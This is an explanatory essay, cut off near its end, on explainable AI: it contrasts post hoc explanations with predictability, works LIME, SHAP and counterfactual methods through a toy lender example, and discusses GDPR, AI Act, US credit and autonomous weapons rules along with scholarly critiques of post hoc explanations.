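# Explainable AI: explaining a decision afterwards and predicting it beforehand

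## What "explainable" can mean

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) defines explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, as the research field that develops and applies algorithms to explain the outputs of AI systems. It traces the name to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the wish for explanations is much older. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. That was comparatively easy because people had written the rules. Most AI systems today learn from data instead, and the result is a mass of numbers, sometimes billions, that mean nothing to a reader.

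A trained model is a mathematical function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The numbers then stay fixed, and people can use the function on new inputs. The separate facts that make up an input are its features. A credit model might take income, debts and payment history as features and return a probability of repayment. An image classifier takes the pixels' colour values as features and returns a label.

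Suppose a lender's model has two features, income and debt, each either high or low. The model returns 1 (approve) if income is high and debt is low, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Nobody needs special methods to understand this model, but because one sentence describes it completely, we can check whether any explanation of it is correct.

Someone who demands that this lender's model be explainable could want any of three things. A refused applicant may want a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the decision that the model or a separate method produces afterwards. An auditor may want step-by-step review, which means inspecting and checking each intermediate step that led to the refusal. Someone deciding whether to apply may want to know what the lender would decide, which requires predictability. Predictability is how well a stated observer can say in advance what the system will do on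 a stated range of inputs.

All of these are called explainability, but having one does not guarantee having the others. An account given after a decision may not let a person check the steps behind it or predict the next decision.

### Understanding a cause, predicting an output

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without defining the term, and sorted its meanings into two categories. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post hoc interpretability concerns what else one can learn from a trained model, for instance through a plain-language description, a highlighted image or a list of similar cases.

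Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, for example, one can prove that training arrives at a single solution. Simulatability comes closest to predictability, since a person who can run the model by hand can forecast any output. An auditor needs decomposability to review the model step by step. Algorithmic transparency provides neither, because a proof about training doesn't show what the trained model will do with a particular applicant.

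Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but notes that human patience is limited. A linear model with a vast number of features, or a very deep decision tree, can therefore be harder to take in than a compact neural network, which Lipton counts against the view that some kinds of model are interpretable by nature. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any one decision runs through only a dozen of them, so an auditor can check that decision quickly without understanding the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares simpler models, still sorts them by Lipton's three levels and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

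The parts of a model can mislead people even when their meaning is clear. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who looks only at that weight may read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". An explanation is one way for the observer to gain that understanding. A justification is an argument that the decision was good, and it need not describe how the system reached the decision.

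The definition does not mention prediction, and the habits Miller describes do not favour it. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without saying what the other thing was, and they are content with one or two causes out of many. An answer that satisfies them can leave out most of what they would need to predict the next decision. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, "because the animal has six legs" is a good answer, but it does not help them tell beetles from bees and flies, which also have six legs.

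People want explanations partly to help them predict. Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control.

Other researchers include prediction in the definition itself. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) call a method interpretable if its users can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their own method summarises large collections of data by picking out typical examples and untypical ones, which they call criticisms. In their experiment, they showed four participants such selections of animal photographs and asked them to assign a new photograph to the right group. Participants got 87.5 percent right with typical and untypical examples, 75 percent with typical ones only, and 55 percent with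 randomly chosen ones. Jitkrittum (2017) listed the number of subjects as an open question in journal-club slides with the same title as the paper.

The definition has nonetheless become popular. Christoph Molnar's textbook, in its chapter *Interpretability*, rewords it as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result" and prints it directly after Miller's. The two definitions differ because a person can understand one decision without being able to predict another. An applicant may understand that the lender approved her because her debt was low and refused her equally well-paid colleague because his was high, yet have no idea what would happen to a neighbour with low debt and a low income. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) fully adopts the prediction standard, holding that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply those rules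 to predict its output correctly. It calls the human user a "meta-predictor", someone whose job is to predict the predictor.

A definition of this kind needs a test, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested two that researchers still use in some form. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. The correct prediction is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. If a credit model approves somebody who is certain to default, the correct prediction is "approve". In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, its output and an explanation, and has to find a change to the input that would produce a different output.

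Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), reversed this second task. The experimenter edits the input, and the person predicts what the model will output on the edited version. This is easier to run at scale because participants don't have to invent the edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a recent version for models that answer questions. A predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and guesses the model's answer to the changed input. The predictor then sees an explanation of the original answer and guesses again. Only an improvement from the first guess to the second counts in favour of the explanation, because people can guess some of a sensible model's answers without one.

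Lipton used "simulatability" to mean a property of the model, but in later work on these tests it means how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs.

Researchers who study what goes on inside models have begun to ask for predictions too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should specify what would happen under changed conditions. In one of its examples, a machine translation model may rely on a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, or it may rely on gender directly. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they imply different outputs on inputs unlike those in the training data, so only a prediction can show which one to act on.

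### Explained without being predictable, and the reverse

A system can be predictable without being explained. Suppose a sealed device has one dial and one lamp. Engineers have tried every setting of the dial thousands of times, and the lamp has always lit above seven and never below. Anyone who has read the test log can predict that the lamp will light at nine, but nobody can explain why. For many purposes, that is enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim list postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation, either because unacceptable results have no serious consequences or because study and practical use have validated the system so well that people trust it even if it is imperfect.

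Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a light switch to illustrate the same gap. Functional understanding means knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Structural understanding covers the circuit, the current and the hot filament. A person can light a room with functional understanding alone, but needs structural understanding to apply what they know to other circuits.

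Explanations could be useful even to somebody who cares only about prediction, because a test log covers only what the engineers tested. They can test every setting of a dial, but for complex tasks, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, nobody can list every scenario in which a system might fail. An explanation that captures how the system works might help predict what it will do in untested cases, though it remains an open question whether the explanations now available do this.

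By contrast, seismologists can explain a large earthquake afterwards but cannot predict the day it will happen. They can identify the fault that slipped, estimate how far it moved and work out why one district shook harder than the next, and their account may be correct in every detail.

Seismologists trying to predict earthquakes lack measurements from deep in the rock, but everything that determines how a model will respond to an input, apart from deliberate randomness, is in a computer file before the input arrives. Anyone with the file and the input can run the model and see its output. This is not much help to the people who care about predictability. The applicant does not have the file, and the supervisor who must decide whether to switch the system on has the file but not next year's cases.

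People can also review every step of a process without being able to predict its outcome. Auditors at a public lottery draw can watch each ball leave the drum and confirm that everything was in order, but this doesn't help them predict next week's numbers.

Lipton observes that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in the post hoc sense, since people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. Admissions officers have attributed their choices to virtues such as leadership or originality, but according to the journalists and social scientists whom Lipton cites, these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, rather than only sounding right. In a credit-scoring example from Martens and colleagues, the explanation cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. An unfaithful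 explanation misdescribes how the decision was made, and any prediction based on it is correct only by luck. The earthquake is a more instructive failure because its explanation is true.

### Predictable to whom, and about what

Describing a system as predictable is incomplete without specifying who can predict its behaviour, for which inputs and in how much detail.

How well an observer can predict a decision depends partly on what they know. A loan officer who knows the lender's rule and has the applicant's file can predict every decision. A friend who knows the rule and the applicant's high income, but not the debt, may have to guess. Training also affects which explanations a person can follow. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) notes that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilities that depend on one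 another), while lay people may be more comfortable with a short list of weighted features.

The range of inputs is easier to overlook. Someone who has only seen the lender deal with high-income applicants will conclude that debt decides everything, and will predict every decision correctly until a low-income applicant without debts applies.

Predictions also differ in detail. A person who has seen only the lender's annual totals might predict that it will approve about a quarter of next year's applicants, without being able to say which ones. The lender's treasurer can use that forecast, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether they will be approved. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose a standard between predicting totals and predicting every decision. They suggest that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how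 a change to a feature will change the output. Anyone who can simulate the whole model can do this, but a person can also do it without being able to simulate the whole model. Their example is a model that judges whether a passage is positive or negative by adding up evidence from thousands of words. Hardly anyone could do that sum in their head, but anyone can look up the weight of one word and see which way the result would move without it.

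### How the common post hoc methods work

Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the current remedy for one complex system is to add another. Most post hoc methods are separate algorithms, and many of them run the model on various inputs and construct an explanation from the results, without examining its internals. Local methods explain a single output, while global methods explain the model's overall behaviour. The two best-known local methods, LIME and SHAP, are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output.

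LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain why a classifier put an email in a certain category, the software makes thousands of copies of the email with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that near-copies count for most. Finally it looks for a short weighted list of words, the simple model g, whose totals come close to the classifier's outputs f on the weighted copies. Formally, it makes the following sum as small as possible while limiting the number of words in g:

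$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here x is the original input, z is one of the copies, D measures distance, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The weights in the finished list are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts they had held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one decision gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A reader of that explanation could predict that the classifier would do badly on texts from other sources, which could not be seen from its test accuracy.

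Ribeiro and colleagues also state the limits of the method. An explanation that is accurate near one input need not be accurate for the model as a whole. If the model behaves in a complicated way even close to that input, there may be no short list that explains it faithfully. Some patterns also can't be expressed in the terms the explanation uses. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches will show that the label depends on the sepia tone.

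SHAP borrows from game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and the problem is how to share it. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to let the players join one at a time, note how much the total rises when each one joins, and average these amounts over all possible orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the sum. The share of feature i is

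$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where F is the set of all features and S is any set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average output over cases in which the features in S have the values of the input in question and the remaining features vary. The difference in square brackets is thus what knowing feature i adds for somebody who already knows the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With no features known, v is the average output overall, or base value.

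Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only this division has three properties together. The base value and the shares sum to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature receives nothing (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not go down (consistency). *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) applied the method to models that combine many decision trees, for which the only earlier method of explaining single outputs lacked consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the uniqueness result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the shares are unique only once somebody has chosen v, and they depend on that choice. Every additional feature doubles the number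 of sets S, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds can therefore list different features as important.

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. For example, the lender would have approved your loan if your debt had been low. Wachter and colleagues proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly to meet the demands of European data protection law. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that the explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. But it is not obvious whether a thousand euros more income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal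 Reasons* (2019) points out that features are measured on scales that do not translate into one another, so whoever builds the method must decide how to compare them. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one.

### The lender, worked through

Suppose the four combinations of income and debt are equally common, and the lender approves an applicant with a high income and low debt. What do the methods let a reader predict about the other three combinations?

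SHAP starts from a base value, the average output, which is 0.25 here because the lender approves one combination in four. Half of the applicants with a high income have low debt, so the average output given a high income is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 given low debt. With both features known, the output is 1. If income is added first, it raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. If it is added second, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The mean of the two gains, 0.375, is the SHAP value for income, and the value for debt is the same. The base value and the two SHAP values add up to the output: 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.

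LIME produces a weighted list. If, for simplicity, all four combinations count equally in the fit, the best list starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for a high income and 0.5 for low debt. Weighting the combinations by closeness changes these figures but never moves an applicant across the halfway mark of 0.5.

A reader can add up the numbers for applicants who lack one or both of the good features. For comparison, the table also includes one counterfactual, "with high debt, the lender would have refused", and the full rule.

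| Applicant | Lender's output | LIME's list, added up | SHAP's shares, added up | One counterfactual | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | (the case explained) | 1 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | open | 0 |
| Low income, high debt | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | open | 0 |

Rounding LIME's totals gives the right decision in every case, though the totals are off. Treating SHAP's shares the same way predicts approval for anyone with one good feature, which is wrong in both cases. This is a misuse of SHAP, because the shares divide up one output, and the formula doesn't guarantee that subtracting a share gives the output for someone else. But it is a natural misuse, since an applicant who sees "income: +0.375" can hardly guess that losing the high income would lower the output by the full 1.

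A cleverer reader could deduce the model's other decisions. If the average output (the base value) is 0.25, all four combinations are equally common and the model only returns 0 or 1, then it approves exactly one combination. This applicant has that combination, so the model must refuse the other three. The deduction is sound, but it relies on the base value and on knowing who applies, not on the two shares of 0.375.

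This deduction fails without knowledge of who applies. A hypothetical second lender approves anyone with a high income, low debt, or both. About 13.4 percent of its applicants have a high income, about 13.4 percent have low debt, and the two are independent, so the average output is again 0.25. For an applicant with both good features, whichever feature is added first raises the average from 0.25 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's share is half of 0.75, or 0.375. The SHAP explanation is identical to the first lender's, but the two lenders disagree about every applicant with exactly one good feature.

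The counterfactual provides less information, but that information is reliable. "With high debt, the lender would have refused" establishes the decision for one of the three remaining combinations of income and debt. The matching statement about income would establish it for another, and since the two changes are equally small, the method must either pick one or report both. Even both statements together don't establish the decision for an applicant with a low income and high debt. A reader will assume that the lender would refuse this applicant too, but that assumption comes from common sense about lenders, not from the explanation.

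The same method would have been more useful to the applicant with both faults. The smallest change that would get this person approved is a higher income and lower debt together. A reader who can trust that this is the smallest change can infer that neither would have been enough alone, and so can work out the whole rule. How much a counterfactual lets a reader predict therefore depends on which decision it explains.

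A model's full rule determines every output, but that rule is the model itself. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Giving the full rule as an explanation is an option for interpretable models, meaning models simple enough for a person to work out the output by hand.

The lender is small but awkward because its function is non-linear, in that the effect of one feature depends on another. Paying off debts changes the decision only if the applicant has a high income. In a linear function, each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. A linear lender might award half a point each for high income and low debt. For an applicant with both, SHAP would then give a base value of 0.5 and a share of 0.25 for each feature. Lundberg and Lee show that, for linear models with independent features, a share equals the feature's weight times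 its distance from the average. Each feature here is half a step above its average, so the reader can double 0.25 to recover the half point and predict all four scores exactly.

The same arithmetic on the real lender gives a weight of 0.75 per feature. Applicants with one fault then score 0.25 and applicants with two score −0.5, when the true output is 0 in both cases. No other weights would match the true outputs either, because a high income would have to add nothing for a person with high debt and a full point for a person with low debt, and a single weight cannot do both. A reader can avoid the problem by listing every case when there are only two features, but thirty yes-or-no features produce more than a billion cases.

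## What laws and military rules ask for

European law gives loan applicants rights over automated decisions mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but European law does not entitle applicants to a lender's full rule, and few will ever see it.

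Lawyers argued for years over whether those words amount to a right to an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues noted that the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding in the way the articles are. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the argument in February 2025, when it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the right exists.

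### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court hearing the case therefore suspected that the agency's account did not match the profiling that had led to the refusal.

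That court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose to CK: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With the formula and the intervals, CK could have worked out her score at another age or address, so the list would have let her predict scores as well as understand the one she received.

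The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and that a complicated system does not excuse a company from giving one. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

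This right gives the person affected a post hoc explanation, which must be faithful because of the words "actually applied", but doesn't let them review the decision step by step. A court or supervisory authority may get closer to such a review, because a company that claims trade secrecy must give it the disputed material so that it can decide how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule when trade secrets were at stake, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

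The statement the Court suggested is a counterfactual, so it gives CK some ability to predict, but a single counterfactual gives the outcome of only one other case. The Court wrote of the "extent" to which a change in the data would have mattered, which may call for more than one such statement, but it left that question to the national judges.

Articles 13 and 14 are the closest the GDPR comes to requiring predictability. They oblige companies to provide the same information about the logic, along with the "envisaged consequences", around the time they obtain a person's data, which may be well before any decision. But a customer can hardly predict their own outcome from a general notice to all customers. The Court read these articles together with Article 15 and held that Article 15's main purpose in automated decisions is to let people express their view and contest the result.

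The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article.

### Explanation and oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to explanation. It covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it also applies when a loan officer approves what the score suggests. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

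Article 86 also requires a post hoc explanation, but arguably a less detailed one than the GDPR does, since an organisation could describe the system's role without describing how the system arrived at its output. But in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

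Article 14 covers human supervision of high-risk systems while they run. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system in a form that lets supervisors understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. For some biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Of the three meanings, step-by-step review fits these requirements best, although supervisors mostly review outputs rather than the steps behind them.

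Supervisors must also be able to detect "unexpected performance". To do this, they need some idea of how the system should behave, so the article presupposes a degree of predictability. It does not specify how much, or for which inputs.

On 8 July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that these requirements address. Article 14, which would have applied from 2 August 2026, now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by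 2 August 2030.

Article 86 is in a different chapter and still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must tell people why they were refused credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, states that the reasons must be "specific", include the "principal reason(s)", and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Like the EU ruling, this in effect requires a faithful post hoc explanation.

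The circular gives two purposes for these notices, which are to help prevent and identify discrimination and to let consumers correct mistakes or "take steps to improve their credit status". The second purpose requires some prediction, which an accurate list of reasons may not support. Suppose a notice gives an applicant's low income and high debt as the reasons for a denial. Paying off the debt would be enough for approval if the lender accepts anyone with either a high income or low debt, but not if it requires both. The same notice could be accurate under either rule.

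The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, but the official guidance on AI has become less certain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, but this did not repeal the underlying law. A law firm's briefing, Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending*, reports that many of the other documents withdrawn that month also interpreted the Act or Regulation B. A trade report, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular of May 2026, numbered 2026-03, with a similar message, but this may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn one.

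### Weapons

A refused loan applicant can contest the decision and perhaps get the loan a few months late, but an attack cannot be undone. The law of armed conflict therefore requires the person who decides to use a weapon to judge its effects in advance. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". A commander who cannot predict roughly what a weapon will do cannot make that comparison, even if a good explanation is available afterwards.

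*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements, meaning that AI should do what we expect and do it for intelligible reasons. A weapon can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, engineers might be able to reconstruct every strike from its logs, even though nobody could have predicted which vehicle it would hit.

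Holland Michel asks what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", so the required level depends on the mission as well as the machine. A weapon that reliably identifies warships on the open sea may be predictable enough there but not in a crowded harbour.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a firmer position in 2021, calling on states to expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" when the weapons are designed or used. The Red Cross asks for prediction as well as explanation, while the rules on credit require only explanation. Draft texts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also address whether users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

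Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a treaty or other binding rules. A group of government experts has a mandate to work out the elements of an agreement, and in November 2026 the governments decided to start developing international rules. Russia and the United States have both opposed a binding treaty.

### Reasons and rationalisations

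Officials often expect a lot from explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, quote DARPA's description of its explainable AI programme, in which the agency calls the technology essential for soldiers to understand, "appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI partners. They argue that post hoc explanations can't achieve such aims, though they don't object to the aims themselves. These explanations are not unique, do not state the system's actual reasons and are produced only after the decision, so people can't use them to plan, to find out why the system decided as it did, or to judge whether anyone deserves blame. When a law requires the reasons for a decision, people who are given a post hoc explanation get only a rationalisation, which Babic and Cohen call "fool's gold".

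*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a lender whose model rejects an application from Steve. LIME explains the rejection by fitting a second, simpler model around his case and reporting that model's weights. Another applicant, Stacey, would receive different weights even though the same lender's model assessed them both.

This is a serious objection to presenting LIME's weights as the lender's reasons. It is a weaker objection to a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the lender's own model on the changed data. "With a high income, you would have got the loan" is then true of the model, even if the lender could have said other true things instead. The Court of Justice's suggestion to the Vienna judges can therefore withstand the criticism if the counterfactual is checked in this way.

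Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, though they admit these may be less accurate in some cases. For images, free text or long medical records, a good enough simple model may not exist. Their work with Savulescu is about what to demand when there isn't one.

### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues distinguish between motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In their example, John fears that he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the service will test it. His wish for a test is his motivating reason. His normative reasons for donating are weak, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues hold that post hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but do not give them. People can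 give normative reasons for a decision without knowing what went on inside the model.

Babic and colleagues imagine 100 patients waiting for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. An algorithm puts all the white patients first, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. A list of the algorithm's weights would be of little use to Tom, who wants to know whether anything could justify this order. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could, short of something like a genuinely random draw. They think people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it, much as people trust paracetamol although how it works is still not fully understood.

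Another of their examples is an allocation rule that is open, simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone could explain this rule and predict its results, but it would still be indefensible, so a decision can be explainable and predictable without being acceptable.

The laws now in force require disclosure of the principles "actually applied" and the factors "actually considered". These are motivating reasons in Babic and colleagues' sense, or the closest thing a machine has to them. A justification therefore does not necessarily replace an explanation under these laws, since a lender that had used a forbidden factor could often find a respectable justification for the same refusal.

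Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an appeal court, which assesses the reasons a trial judge gave and does not ask what really moved the judge. But the judge stated those reasons when deciding the case. In *SEC v. Chenery*, which Babic and Cohen cite in their earlier article, the US Supreme Court ruled that judges may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, even if someone later thinks of better ones.

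Justification is also a poor basis for predicting decisions. Two hospitals could have equally defensible rules for allocating kidneys and rank the same patient quite differently.

### When the explainer is the opponent

Bordt and colleagues argue that incentives are also a problem. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, so the two sides cooperate. But a bank that has refused a loan wants an accurate model and an explanation that nobody can contest, because the applicant may use whatever the bank discloses against it. The bank can get such an explanation without lying, since a complicated model's output usually has no single correct explanation and the bank can choose among the candidates.

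They ran four explanation methods on one model's prediction about one person described by 12 features. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, ranked the ninth highest. A bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and, for methods such as SHAP, the reference group it compares the applicant with.

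The reference group alone can be enough. Suppose the second lender from the earlier example, which approves anyone with a high income, low debt or both, has refused an applicant who has neither. The table gives the SHAP shares for that refusal under three reference groups, assuming that income and debt are independent in each.

| Reference group | Base value | Share of low income | Share of high debt |
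|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a high income, half have low debt | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 10% have a high income, 90% have low debt | 0.91 | −0.055 | −0.855 |
| 90% have a high income, 10% have low debt | 0.91 | −0.855 | −0.055 |

Every row has the same model, applicant and decision, and all the sums are correct. Yet a lender that does not want to discuss how it measures income can pick the second group and report debt as the principal reason. The applicant sees neither the model nor the group, so she cannot tell that the lender has done this.

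A regulator could remove much of this freedom by prescribing one method, its settings and one reference group, though the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking the explanations would solve the problem, because an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the operator any discretion has to forbid black-box models for that use and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

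### Contesting a decision without forecasting the next

However, a person contesting a past decision may not need to predict future ones. Suppose the lender's file still lists a debt that the applicant repaid last year. An explanation that names the debt is enough for her to spot the error and ask for a new decision. She doesn't need to know how the lender would treat her neighbour, or how it will treat her in five years. Since the Court of Justice ties the right to information mainly to contesting decisions, an explanation with little predictive value could still satisfy the GDPR.

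The reply works well for errors of fact if the explanation is faithful. An applicant given the explanation in the second row of the table might spend weeks disputing her debt when the error was in her income. The reply works less well for discrimination, because someone who suspects that her address counted against her needs to know what the lender would have decided if she had lived elsewhere. That requires a prediction, though only about one changed input to a model that already exists.

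Bordt and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means using the explanation to do better next time. The reply fails for recourse because an applicant who spends a year paying off her debts has to know what the lender will decide at the end of that year. By then, the lender may have retrained its model, and its reasons may have changed.

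## What has been proved about predicting a model from an explanation

An applicant who wants a better decision next time has to work out how the model would respond to a change. The two hypothetical lenders described earlier had the same SHAP explanation for one applicant but disagreed about others. Since 2022, researchers have proved that such pairs exist for many commonly used model types, and have worked out which explanations avoid the problem.

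### The same attribution from opposite models

Suppose a lender's model uses only one feature, income, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Incomes of 20, 40 and 60 thousand euros are equally common. The table shows three models the lender might have.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 20 thousand | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Score at 40 thousand | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score at 60 thousand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
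| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| SHAP value of income at 40 thousand | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Effect of a rise from 40 to 60 thousand | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

When a model has a single feature, that feature's SHAP value is the score minus the average score. Models A and B give an applicant who earns 40 thousand the same score and the same attribution, +0.1. If the applicant's income rose to 60 thousand, the score would rise by 0.2 under A but fall by 0.5 under B. The sign of the attribution does not predict the direction of the change either, since the score would also rise by 0.2 under model C, where the attribution is negative.

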